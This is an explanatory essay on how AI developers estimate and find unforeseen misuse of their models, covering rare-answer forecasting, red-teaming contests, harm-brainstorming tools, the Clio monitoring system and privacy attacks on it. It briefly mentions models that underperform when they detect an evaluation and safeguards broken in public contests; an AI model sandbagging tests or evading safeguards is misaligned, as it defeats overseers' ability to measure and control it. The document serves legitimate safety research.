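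Partial detection also makes the estimates unreliable. If a checker notices only one harmful answer in ten, zero detections in 3,000 tests are compatible with a true rate of 1 per cent, ten times the earlier figure. With a million requests a day, that would be 10,000 harmful answers. The problem is usually worse for Good–Turing estimates, because the types that investigators miss are seldom a random selection. A filter built for known weapons can't recognise anything else, so its records could contain hardly any types seen only once and make the list look almost complete.

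Finally, both methods count cases without weighting them by harm. Suppose 999 frauds cost $1,000 each and a single attack on a hospital network costs $100 million. The attack is one case in a thousand but causes 99 per cent of the damage. A developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure to show that its model assists such an attack in fewer than one in ten million requests. Even then, at $100 million an attack, the damage could average $10 a request.

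Partial detection is probably the easiest of these weaknesses to reduce, since a developer can plant examples of misuse and count how many its checker finds. But the developer can only plant kinds of misuse it knows about.

### Forecasting rare answers

A developer can learn more from a set of test requests by sending each one many times. A model may refuse a request 999 times and answer it the thousandth time. The request's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model answers it, is then 0.1 per cent, and a single test would almost certainly have recorded a refusal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small probabilities to predict what would happen when a model received far more requests.

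They look at the worst request, meaning the one most likely to produce the harmful answer. As the number of requests n grows, the worst one tends to get worse. If p(n) is the elicitation probability to expect for the worst request among n, their method assumes that, for large n,

−log p(n) = C·n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest probabilities in a small test and then extend the line to larger numbers. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for questions such as how high the worst flood in a century will be.

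Suppose the worst of 100 requests succeeds one time in a million, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by two-thirds. The next two values are 2.67 and 1.78, which means the worst of 10,000 requests should succeed about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. A developer who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no harmful answer.

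Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with a model generating 100,000 requests for each. When the method used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, its prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all the settings they tried. The method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of forecasts, while a simpler statistical method did so in 72 per cent. Underestimates are more serious than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

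Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword indicating the harmful information. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

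The total risk can be high even when no single request is very dangerous. If people send 500,000 requests, each with a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast with that margin is much more informative than a clean test. The larger uncertainty is whether the method works outside the experiment. Jones and colleagues forecast at most a thousandfold increase in requests, whereas they say the models in use handle billions a day. They didn't study adversaries who adapt, and they assumed that later requests would be of the same kind as the test requests. They suggest repeating the forecasts while a model is in use, which would reduce but not remove this last problem.

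Later researchers have worked on reducing the computation needed to measure such small probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that steers a model towards harmful answers, then corrects for the steering when calculating how often the original model would give them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another way to estimate rare behaviour and suggests using the results as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

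With any of these methods, somebody must first decide which behaviour to count. A developer can forecast how often a model will give out dangerous chemical information because it has thought of that danger and can write a test for it. If the developer had never thought of fake dating apps, its test would have counted every message from the invented personas as acceptable.

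## How do developers look for unforeseen misuse before release?

To find misuses they have not thought of, developers gather suggestions before release from specialists, testers, members of the public and, increasingly, other language models. Each source overlooks different misuses, so it helps to know the limits of each.

### Threat modelling with specialists

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, set out a way to judge whether people are likely to misuse a system for a particular malicious purpose. Which system to assess is usually obvious. To find the malicious purposes, they suggest asking experts in different fields, studying how people misused earlier systems, and working down from published lists of risks to specific applications. They also suggest considering what worries policymakers and looking for weak points in high-risk systems.

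A developer might invite a fraud investigator to explain how fraudsters choose their victims, what they need at each step and where most of them fail. The investigator and the developer's staff then agree on what would count as success, such as a demand for money that a beekeeper would mistake for an official letter, and try to get the model to produce it. Goldstein and Sastry recommend a safety margin. If the model nearly succeeds, the developer should treat the misuse as plausible, because better tools or further training may later let it succeed.

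A fraud investigator can tell a developer about frauds that she sees routinely but the company doesn't know about. However, she knows mainly her own field, and she can help only if someone thinks to invite her.

Specialists can also misjudge a threat within their own field. Goldstein and Sastry warn of "mirroring", in which analysts assume that adversaries would misuse a system as the analysts themselves would. In their example from the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. That didn't happen, but criminals did use encryption to hide what they were doing.

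### Open-ended red teaming

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system cause harm so that the developer can find its weaknesses first. In an open-ended exercise, the organiser gives testers access to the model and a broad instruction. The testers try whatever occurs to them and report anything worrying. Staff then sort the reports into kinds of problem and identify any that aren't already on the developer's list.

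Many exercises instead start from a list of harmful behaviours. Gray Swan (2025) reported on a month-long public contest, held with AISI, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. Every attempt targeted one of 44 harmful behaviours that the organisers had chosen. The contest tested the models thoroughly for those behaviours, but participants could have found others only by accident.

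*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and concludes that the organiser's instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. Some instructions told people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named one area of risk and listed its subcategories.

In one experiment, researchers rewrote real instructions from five organisations to cover three areas of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For each version, an AI model wrote 100 attacks and tried them on five other models, making 22,500 attacks in all. Attacks succeeded more often with the broadest and the most specific instructions than with those in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions defined the harm.

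However, a successful attack doesn't necessarily reveal a new kind of harm. An example may help testers succeed but also steer them towards similar attacks. And because an AI model carried out the attacks, people might respond to the instructions differently.

Employees know the system best, but Goldstein and Sastry point out that as testers they may think alike, lack expertise in some threats or run out of time. They may also have a reason not to look for new problems if they believe the company wants to ship the product. Outside contractors bring wider experience, though a non-disclosure agreement may keep them from discussing their findings publicly. An independent body could oversee the testing and spare testers from repeating the same vetting at every company.

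A tester who thinks of a misuse may still fail to get the model to do it, which Goldstein and Sastry call the capability elicitation problem. A small team can therefore report in good faith that a model can't do something, and the public can prove it wrong within weeks. Testers also judge a model mostly by its answers, so they would probably have missed the dating-app business, whose individual messages looked harmless.

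### OpenAI's public call for ideas

In late 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, called Preparedness, to study catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. It also launched the Preparedness Challenge, a public competition to identify "less obvious areas of concern". OpenAI offered $25,000 in API credits to each of up to ten winners and hoped to recruit some of the best entrants. Entrants filled out a survey, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Announces Preparedness Team And $25k API Credits For Top Survey Responses*.

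OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. It counted the challenge as part of its work on "unknown unknowns" and graded entries on clarity, technical rigour, uniqueness and the scale of the possible damage. The best entries included a proof of concept and explained what AI added compared with methods that didn't use it. OpenAI chose ten winners and published the titles of nine. Their themes included finance, health care, privacy, transport and cybercrime.

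Roughly 70 per cent of entrants stressed a danger that OpenAI already knew about, that its models would make malicious people more persuasive. They wrote about online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. None of the nine published titles mentions political persuasion.

OpenAI may have encouraged this, because the announcement that invited entries also listed four kinds of catastrophic risk that the new team would track, starting with "individualized persuasion". Entrants also worked separately, so they couldn't see that hundreds of others had the same idea. An organiser could reduce the repetition by publishing the topics already received, or by asking each entrant for five ideas and ignoring the first.

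The worry about persuasion was reasonable. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, in which a model could change participants' beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between countries and between topics such as finance and health. But the number of people who name a danger shows how easily it comes to mind. That number is a poor guide to how likely the danger is, and it can't help developers find dangers that everybody has overlooked.

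It is hard to tell how many unforeseen risks the challenge found. OpenAI says that it revealed new types of risk, but not which of them were new to the company. At least one winning theme, cybercrime, belonged to a category that the team already planned to track. The rules also rewarded technical rigour and scale of damage. A beekeeper who had heard of a new fraud would have scored badly on both, and might have had little use for API credits. Cheap tools make small, unusual frauds worthwhile, and a contest with these rules will tend to miss them.

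OpenAI later held another public contest, asking people to find previously unreported vulnerabilities and harmful behaviours in gpt-oss-20b, one of its open-weight models. ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* reports more than 600 submissions. This time, entrants could run the model themselves to test their ideas. The same blogger received an honourable mention, partly for work on models that underperform when they detect an evaluation. That finding is useful, but it describes how a model behaves rather than a misuse somebody might attempt.

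### Structured scenario writing

Scenario methods are meant to keep people from settling on their first idea. In the Futures Wheel, a team writes an assumption in the middle of a board, such as "everyone has a chatbot companion", and asks what would happen next. The team writes the answers in a ring around the assumption, then asks the same question about each answer until there are three rings. In Empathy Mapping, the team picks a person the system affects and writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. A team looking for misuse could pick a scammer.

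Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia tried both methods in ten workshops with 54 people (*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, 2026). Half the teams had an AI assistant. Six teams discussed a chatbot companion, and two of these brainstormed freely for comparison. The structured methods did clearly better, so the last four teams used only those to discuss a system for allocating donated kidneys.

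For the chatbot, teams with the assistant produced 48 per cent more ideas, counting benefits and remedies as well as risks. They listed 96 risks, 20 per cent more than the other teams' 80. Independent raters gave the two sets of risks almost equal novelty scores, 1.83 and 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 3. For the kidney system, the totals were 46 and 42. Each combination of topic, method and assistance had only one team, so a single talkative group could have produced differences of this size.

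The risks people raised tended to concern society and the long term, while the assistant's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. The assistant could also look up real incidents, and it showed some teams cases of romance fraud involving relationship chatbots.

Participants were instructed to think as the company's developers and to name risks that developers could realistically address. This could hinder a search for unforeseen misuse, because a team may leave out a misuse that nobody in the company could do anything about.

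*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 members of the US public using a structured set of questions. Each person imagined an AI that could follow any instruction, chose the task it would change most, and described the harm if people misused it or it had unintended effects. About 13 per cent mentioned manipulation and a similar share mentioned misinformation, but only 4 per cent, or about 12 people, mentioned help to criminals. This may be because of the order of the questions, since someone who has just chosen medical research as the task is more likely to think about patients and doctors than about thieves. Participants did raise some harms missing from experts' lists, such as distrust of institutions, so such a survey may be better at finding overlooked victims than overlooked kinds of misuser.

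### Language models that propose harms

A language model can suggest possible harms at almost no cost, and several research groups have built tools that use this ability. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) starts from a description of an AI system and draws up a grid. Each row is a person or group the system affects, and each column is a way it can go wrong. For a hiring system, one cell pairs an applicant with a wrongful rejection. The tool turns each cell into an unfinished sentence, "you may be harmed because...", which people or a language model complete.

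Buçinca and colleagues gave the sentences for five systems to 98 paid online workers and to GPT-3, and collected 4,113 answers. Only 7 per cent were nonsense or described no harm. For a system that monitors messages at work, the workers named an average of 13.7 different kinds of harm for each affected group, GPT-3 named 14.1, and the two together named 19.2. The combined set had roughly twice as many answers as either half, so it would probably have contained more kinds of harm even if the workers and GPT-3 had tended to name the same ones. But they emphasised different harms, which suggests that the larger number of answers doesn't explain the whole increase.

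AHA! is designed to find the consequences of a system's errors, but a system used for fraud may be making no errors. In early trials, when the description didn't say how the system's output would be used, both people and GPT-3 sometimes described objectionable uses of the system instead of harmful consequences. The researchers changed the wording to prevent this. Those answers would be useful to someone looking for misuse. That person could build a grid that replaces the errors with intentions, such as stealing or impersonating.

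*Farsight* (2024) presents a tool that runs alongside the program in which developers write instructions for a model. The tool shows news reports of similar systems that caused harm. It also uses a language model to suggest intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses, and the people each might hurt. For a classifier that detects abusive posts, it suggested that hate groups could use the classifier to find recruits.

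In the study, 42 Google employees first listed possible harms of an AI feature unaided. Each then used one of three aids, which were Farsight, a simpler version of it and a written guide, before working unaided again on a similar feature. Those who used the full tool listed an average of 2.4 more harms when they worked unaided again, and those who used the simpler one listed 3 more. The guide made almost no difference. Both versions of Farsight also led more people to consider misuse than the guide did. One participant admitted starting from a very American point of view and not considering that a government might use the technology to monitor people's phones.

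Seven raters judged how likely and how severe the harms were, and their average ratings didn't change significantly. But the raters barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed an improvement or a decline in quality.

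Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, rely more on recorded events. Their tool compares a new product with 2,034 past incidents and picks out the most relevant, even if they involved a different kind of product. An AI judge preferred its choices to those of a simpler system in 86 per cent of comparisons. A language model had also supplied the ratings used to train the tool, so part of this success may reflect agreement between models. The 21 participants in a separate study pointed out features missing from the tool, such as which vulnerable groups an incident affected, and Tang and colleagues added 13 of them. The tool could alert a developer to a fraud already known elsewhere, but not to one that nobody has recorded.

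All these tools make more work for the people who read their suggestions. A language model could easily rewrite the beekeeper fraud for 10,000 other hobbies and professions, and a planner who spent five minutes on each version would need more than 800 hours to read them all. The professionals who tried AHA! said it replaced the work of imagining harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. None of these studies checked later whether the harms people listed had happened.

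### How well did earlier forecasts do?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2018 by Miles Brundage and colleagues, warned of threats to digital, physical and political security. Goldstein and Sastry give cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and persuasion and deception as examples of the three. All three have since appeared in some form. One criminal used Claude to extort money from organisations, a Russian team wrote software for drones that choose their own targets, and propagandists ran fake news sites.

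These forecasts count as correct, but forecasts this broad are easy to get right. A forecast of AI-assisted cyberattacks comes true whether the attacker is an intelligence service or a student, and whether the attacker steals money or medical records. Such a forecast can help governments decide which fields to watch, but it gives a developer little help in building a safeguard.

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2, an early language model, to generate propaganda, and released it in stages over nine months, as *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) recounts. Propagandists did take up language models, as OpenAI had feared, but the operations Anthropic described in 2026 came years later, used far more capable models and mostly failed to find an audience. Some earlier propaganda may have gone unnoticed, because nobody was monitoring the people who ran GPT-2 on their own computers. OpenAI's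 *How we think about safety and alignment* now cites the GPT-2 decision as an example of "outsized caution" relative to a system's apparent power. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that view, since it sells access to its models.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company at first designed its rules and detection systems mainly for the dangers it had predicted, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a model that writes code. It later stopped hundreds of people who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

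The malware forecast also seems to have been early. OpenAI doesn't say how much malware it had found by 2022, but most of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's later study had asked for help with malware.

In one case, OpenAI foresaw that its models could be used for propaganda but probably misjudged how. People running earlier propaganda campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of the text its models would produce. It later came to believe that short posts, which amplify misleading content or draw people to it, could be the greater risk. Short comments have since appeared in Kenya, and thousands of articles have appeared on the French agency's sites.

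OpenAI says that it did not expect some misuses, and that it foresaw others but not how common they would be. It doesn't say which group the medical spam or the racist role-play belonged to. The difference matters because a developer that didn't think of a misuse needs to search more widely, while one that thought of it but gave it too low a priority needs to rank risks better. Grok's sexualised images, which the industry had probably foreseen, look like a risk that was ranked too low.

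Complete misses are harder to document, because people don't write down what they haven't thought of. The encryption analysts are an exception, because they recorded what they feared and were wrong about both the adversary and the harm. We can't calculate an overall success rate for misuse forecasts, since few include a date or a probability, and famous false alarms are easier to remember than correct forecasts that drew little attention. In these cases, though, forecasters were better at naming a broad kind of harm than at predicting who would cause it, how, when or how often.

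### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

A good warning can look wrong if people act on it and prevent the harm. If OpenAI's fear of propaganda led it to build safeguards that kept propagandists away, the lack of propaganda would be a success for the forecast. This may well have happened in some cases. But any failed forecast could be excused this way, so the explanation needs evidence that could also have counted against it.

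Developers can test a safeguard by relaxing it for some users and seeing whether misuse increases. OpenAI did something close to this in a pilot study of longer texts. It found that length limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules, so the limits had probably not been preventing much harm.

Another test compares companies that acted on a warning with one that did not. The large number of sexualised images made with Grok suggests that people wanted to make such images and that restrictions at other companies had been stopping them. The comparison is imperfect, because a company with the same tool but no social network might have seen far fewer of these images.

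A third test uses open-weight models. If a closed model's safeguards were preventing a certain misuse, that misuse should become more common once people can download a model of similar ability. If it doesn't, something else was probably preventing it, such as the difficulty of finding an audience. Researchers would need to look for direct evidence of the misuse in fake accounts or victims' reports.

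Forecasters could make such tests easier by writing down two probabilities in advance. One might say that a certain fraud has a 40 per cent chance of appearing within a year if the developer does nothing, and a 10 per cent chance if it adds a particular filter. If the fraud didn't appear that year, this would prove little, since it had a 60 per cent chance of not appearing even without the filter. With a hundred such forecasts, we could check whether the frauds appeared about as often as predicted, both where developers had added the filter and where they hadn't. If developers chose at random which filters to add first, we could also tell whether the filters had caused any difference between the two groups.

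## What can monitoring after release reveal?

After release, a developer can look at how people use a model instead of guessing how they might use it. But people send AI assistants millions of messages a day, far more than any staff could read, so the developer needs a way to pick out the conversations worth reading.

### Searching with and without a list

Developers can search for kinds of abuse they already know about. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a set of classifiers, which are Claude models that are each prompted or trained to detect one type of violation during a conversation. The company also computes a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image and compares it with those of known child abuse images, but this only detects images already in the database. A classifier trained on phishing might flag the letter to beekeepers even if nobody had written such a letter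 before, but it would not have been trained to detect the fake dating apps.

The other way is to sort everything people do with the model and then ask which uses could be harmful. Anthropic's researchers call this approach "bottom-up" and the first "top-down", according to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*.

Anthropic also uses hierarchical summarisation, a method between the two, in which a model summarises conversations for human reviewers. The model has a written list of potential harms, but Anthropic also instructs it to flag openly harmful use that isn't on the list. This helps with unlisted harm that is obvious, but less with harm spread across conversations that each look innocent.

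### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's bottom-up monitoring tool, which was renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Clio first extracts "facets" from each conversation in a sample. Some facets are counts, such as the number of messages. For others, a small model answers a question, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. If one scammer asks in Polish for a letter charging beekeepers a registration fee and another asks for the same letter in Spanish, the model should describe both tasks in nearly the same way.

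Clio then converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means uses the embeddings to sort the answers into k groups, where k may be in the thousands. It starts with k centres, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

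A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and short description for the group. To protect privacy, Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any description that contains private information. Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad headings at the top, and draws them on a map. An analyst can start at the heading "writing" and work down to a group that looks odd. In 2024, processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

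### Tests of accuracy and privacy

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, which Claude had written on 20 known topics. Clio put 94 per cent of them under the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it got 84 per cent right. Tamkin and colleagues think accuracy fell partly because Claude tended to avoid writing about such subjects, which made the test conversations worse. Staff also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96 per cent of them accurate.

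The topics in these tests averaged about a thousand conversations each. An unforeseen misuse might appear in only a few dozen conversations in a million, and none of the tests measured how often Clio would put so few conversations in their own group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

For the privacy test, a model graded 5,000 real conversations and the material Clio produced from them. About 10 per cent of the conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation, compared with about 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. The grading model was correct on about 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples.

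These privacy figures don't apply when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse. Anthropic then leaves out the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. An investigator may well be looking for a group of two or three accounts, which the ordinary version would discard.

### What Clio found

Clio's best-documented find was a spam network. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and they stood apart from other users on Clio's map. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio also exposed a set of accounts that used one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude. In several of these schemes, the wording varied enough to defeat a simple text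 search.

Anthropic has also used Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, then ran Clio on conversations where Claude used this ability. The safety team used the results to adjust its safeguards and act against some accounts. In the months before that year's US elections, the team studied groups of conversations about American politics. Most of the activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules already prohibited.

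Tamkin and colleagues don't name any kind of harm that nobody at Anthropic had thought of, although they present this as monitoring for unknown unknowns. Spam, reselling and campaigning were all familiar. In the best cases, Clio found a known harm being carried out in a way that the existing filters missed. That is valuable, but an example of a new harm would be stronger evidence that monitoring can reveal unforeseen misuse.

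Clio can also reveal mistakes in the classifiers by comparing how worrying each group looks with how often the classifiers flag it. The classifiers had been missing translations of sexually explicit text, and wrongly flagging job applicants' CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing how hard their characters could hit.

The published results cover only free and individual paid accounts, not business customers or anyone who reaches Claude through the API. Anthropic runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but not on traffic from customers whose contracts forbid it to keep their data. These gaps matter because custom applications, like the nature reserve's bird guide, usually reach the model through an API.

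### Letting outsiders ask the questions

Clio's users don't need a list of misuses, but they do need to choose what information it extracts from each conversation, and people outside Anthropic may choose differently. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot in which research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. METR used conversations with Claude Code to estimate how much time the models save programmers, and its early results suggest that newer models save more. None of the three groups set out to study misuse, but their results included some. Anthropic says it passes such findings to its safeguards team.

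According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the researchers tested their questions on a public collection of chats and never saw the conversations in Anthropic's own data. Anthropic ran the questions on that data and read every description before handing it over. It edited or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups in each study, not counting one badly worded Oxford question that it dropped entirely. The contracts let Anthropic review the work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that could help people break its rules, but not for embarrassing findings.

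This independence is real but limited. Anthropic chose partners it already knew and removed descriptions of how users had got round its safeguards, which a researcher studying misuse would particularly want to see.

Anthropic also warned its partners not to use the groups to measure how common a harm is. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", it will find a fault in all of them. A group's description tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in it, and two runs on the same data produce different groups. The accuracy figures from 2024 apply to questions about a conversation's topic, not to judgements about behaviour.

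### From one case to a detection rule

A suspicious group of conversations is only a lead, so AI companies employ threat-intelligence teams to find out who is behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) reports that its team combined Clio, hierarchical summarisation and classifiers. In the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, investigators typically read the flagged conversations, looked for other accounts using the same internet infrastructure, and banned those they could link to the operation. They then recorded its distinctive features so that automatic systems could detect it next time.

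A classifier built for a known danger can also lead investigators to activity it was not designed to detect. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The content and the institution involved worried investigators enough that they looked further, and they found the life-science platform mentioned earlier, which served dozens of researchers. The company later searched a month of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

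In September 2026, Anthropic described conventional weapons software as one of several new categories of misuse it had identified since its November 2025 report. It published six cases, four about the software itself and two about buying parts or gathering intelligence. Governments and United Nations panels have usually uncovered such weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas Anthropic could see some of the engineering as it happened. It has since launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Its researchers also built new tests of how well models can help to engineer weapons and locate people, so a discovery made after release should improve the testing of later models.

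Anthropic had foreseen this harm, since its rules already prohibited weapons development. The company seems to have learned mainly who was causing it and how. It doesn't report what first drew its attention to these groups or how well the new classifiers work.

Whoever writes a detection rule must decide how broad to make it. A rule that matched the Yemeni cell's file names would hardly ever flag an innocent person, but it would miss the next team, which will use other names. Broadening the rule to all flight-control software would catch that team, along with thousands of drone hobbyists. Suppose a classifier between these extremes catches 90 per cent of conversations about weapons and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. If 100 conversations in a million are about weapons, it flags 90 of them and about 1,000 innocent ones, so about 11 of every 12 flags are false. The share of false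 flags rises as misuse becomes rarer, and someone has to check the flags before banning anybody.

### Tips and public databases

A company can also warn others about what it has found. Anthropic gave details of the dating-app studio to the other AI developers whose models the studio used, and told Apple and Google how the apps had got through their reviews. When it found that a weapons team was also working on other platforms, it told the companies that run them. Anthropic also receives tips, such as the one from OpenAI about the Kenyan political posts.

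A developer can learn about one of Aven's "unknown knowns" from a tip of this kind. But the sender decides whether to send it, and can only describe misuse it has recognised. Anthropic doesn't report what the recipients did with its warnings.

Anyone can consult a public incident database. The AI Incident Database, for example, has an entry on influence and cybercrime operations that used Claude, from which developers at other companies could learn about the operations. The entry lists Anthropic's report of March 2025, trade-press articles and a blog post. The blog post discusses Anthropic's report, and the articles seem to as well, so the entry largely relies on Anthropic's account.

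Such databases also depend on what companies choose to publish, except where the law requires them to report. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. That total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Claude isn't available, so it is not a count of serious misuse. Still, Anthropic has publicly described only a tiny fraction of these accounts.

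### What monitoring cannot see

A developer cannot see how people use an open-weight model on their own computers, or how they use finished tools that no longer need its model, such as Mali's surveillance platform and the Yemeni cell's simulation program.

Some providers of hosted models agree to keep no record of certain customers' conversations, often for good reasons such as commercial secrecy. A classifier may still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can search the conversations later for a pattern. The life-science platform used a service of this kind to hide its content. After the bans, its customers continued to reach Claude through similar services.

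Accounts also don't reliably show who is using a model. One reseller's account carried requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, while some organisations spread their requests over thousands of fake accounts. When a project uses several companies' models, as the dating-app studio did, each company sees only the work done with its own models. Even a developer that sees every message can't see what happens afterwards, such as whether a beekeeper pays.

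Monitoring can discover a misuse only after somebody has started it. In the earlier break-even formula, a ban limits N, the number of uses. If a swindler sends r letters a day and the developer stops him after T days, the tool pays when

rT(v − c) > F.

Suppose he sends 1,000 letters a day at a margin of $1 each, and the developer bans him after ten days. If the tool cost $200,000 to build, he loses $190,000. If it cost $2,000, he recovers that by the end of the second day and makes $8,000 by the time he is banned. The cheaper a tool is to build, the sooner the developer must detect it to make it unprofitable. He still has the code after the ban, so his next attempt will cost even less. If a single use is enough to cause the harm, a ban comes too late for the victim, though investigators may still learn enough to protect others.

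### The privacy objection

People tell AI assistants about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A search for known abuse can be limited to signs of that abuse, but a search for misuse that nobody has thought of has no such limit, because any conversation might be relevant. Platformer points out that another company could also easily use a similar technique for advertising, persuasion or surveillance. The Iranian unit that searched tweets for opposition accounts was doing related work.

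Tamkin and colleagues reply that such clustering methods were already widespread, that most staff see only descriptions of groups, and that Clio doesn't support analysis by location. They also say that Anthropic doesn't ban anyone based on a group alone, and that publishing the details lets outsiders judge the system. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations. This is true of the research version, but in safety investigations a few authorised staff may read flagged conversations.

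Even the research version may reveal more than it should. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers. Their data mixed invented medical conversations with real chats from a public collection. The attacker could add conversations to the data and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. In up to 65 per cent of cases, the attacker could infer the target's illness from Clio's published descriptions, and these inferences were nearly always right. With 100,000 conversations in the data, the attack produced an answer less often, but its answers were just as reliable.

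Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. For the 2026 pilot, it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published results. They identified nobody, although they linked one group to a popular open-source program. Anthropic considers an attack with planted conversations possible but impractical, because the attacker wouldn't know a study's dates in advance and few of the conversations would end up in the sample.

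Annamalai and colleagues answer that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details beforehand. They also doubt that the numbers are much of an obstacle. Anthropic's own September report supports them, describing a company that sent Claude nearly 3 million requests in a day through fraudulent accounts.

Sampling still protects most people. In the experiment, the target's conversation was always in the data. If a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, each has a 1 in 400 chance of being included. Someone who has discussed an illness in 20 separate conversations has about a 5 per cent chance that at least one is included. The risk to a random user is therefore far below 65 per cent, but it is not zero, and an attacker might have several targets.

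Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, offer a mathematical guarantee in place of Clio's reliance on a model's judgement. Their system satisfies differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect what the system publishes. Let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that differ by a single conversation, and let M be the system. For every possible set of outputs E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ,

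where ε and δ are small numbers that the operator chooses. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, a description that had a 1 per cent chance of appearing without your conversation has at most a 2.7 per cent chance with it. To achieve this, the system adds random noise to its counts, skips groups that seem too small, and writes each description only from common keywords.

This guarantee would defeat most attempts to find a lone misuser. It prevents any single conversation from noticeably changing the output, even if that conversation is the only one in which somebody plans a new kind of fraud. Liu and colleagues suggest that providers could use such summaries to detect violations of their policies, which may work for something as widespread as the spam network. To find a lone misuser, investigators must remove the protection and rely on rules about who may look and why. Outsiders have had little chance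 to check how well those rules work, because the privacy standard that Anthropic gave the Imperial team did not cover the company's internal use of Clio.

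## How do safety frameworks treat risks that are not on their lists?

An investigator who finds a new kind of misuse can ban the accounts behind it, but the company's leadership decides whether to test the next model for that misuse or delay a release because of it. Large AI developers have safety frameworks that describe how they make such decisions. A typical framework names a few dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and commits the company to certain steps when a model crosses one. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also promised to look for dangers that weren't on its list, but OpenAI later dropped that promise.

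### The promise of 2023

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI would score models from low to critical in each category, and promised not to release a model that still scored above medium after safeguards. It described the list as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of the framework's five elements.

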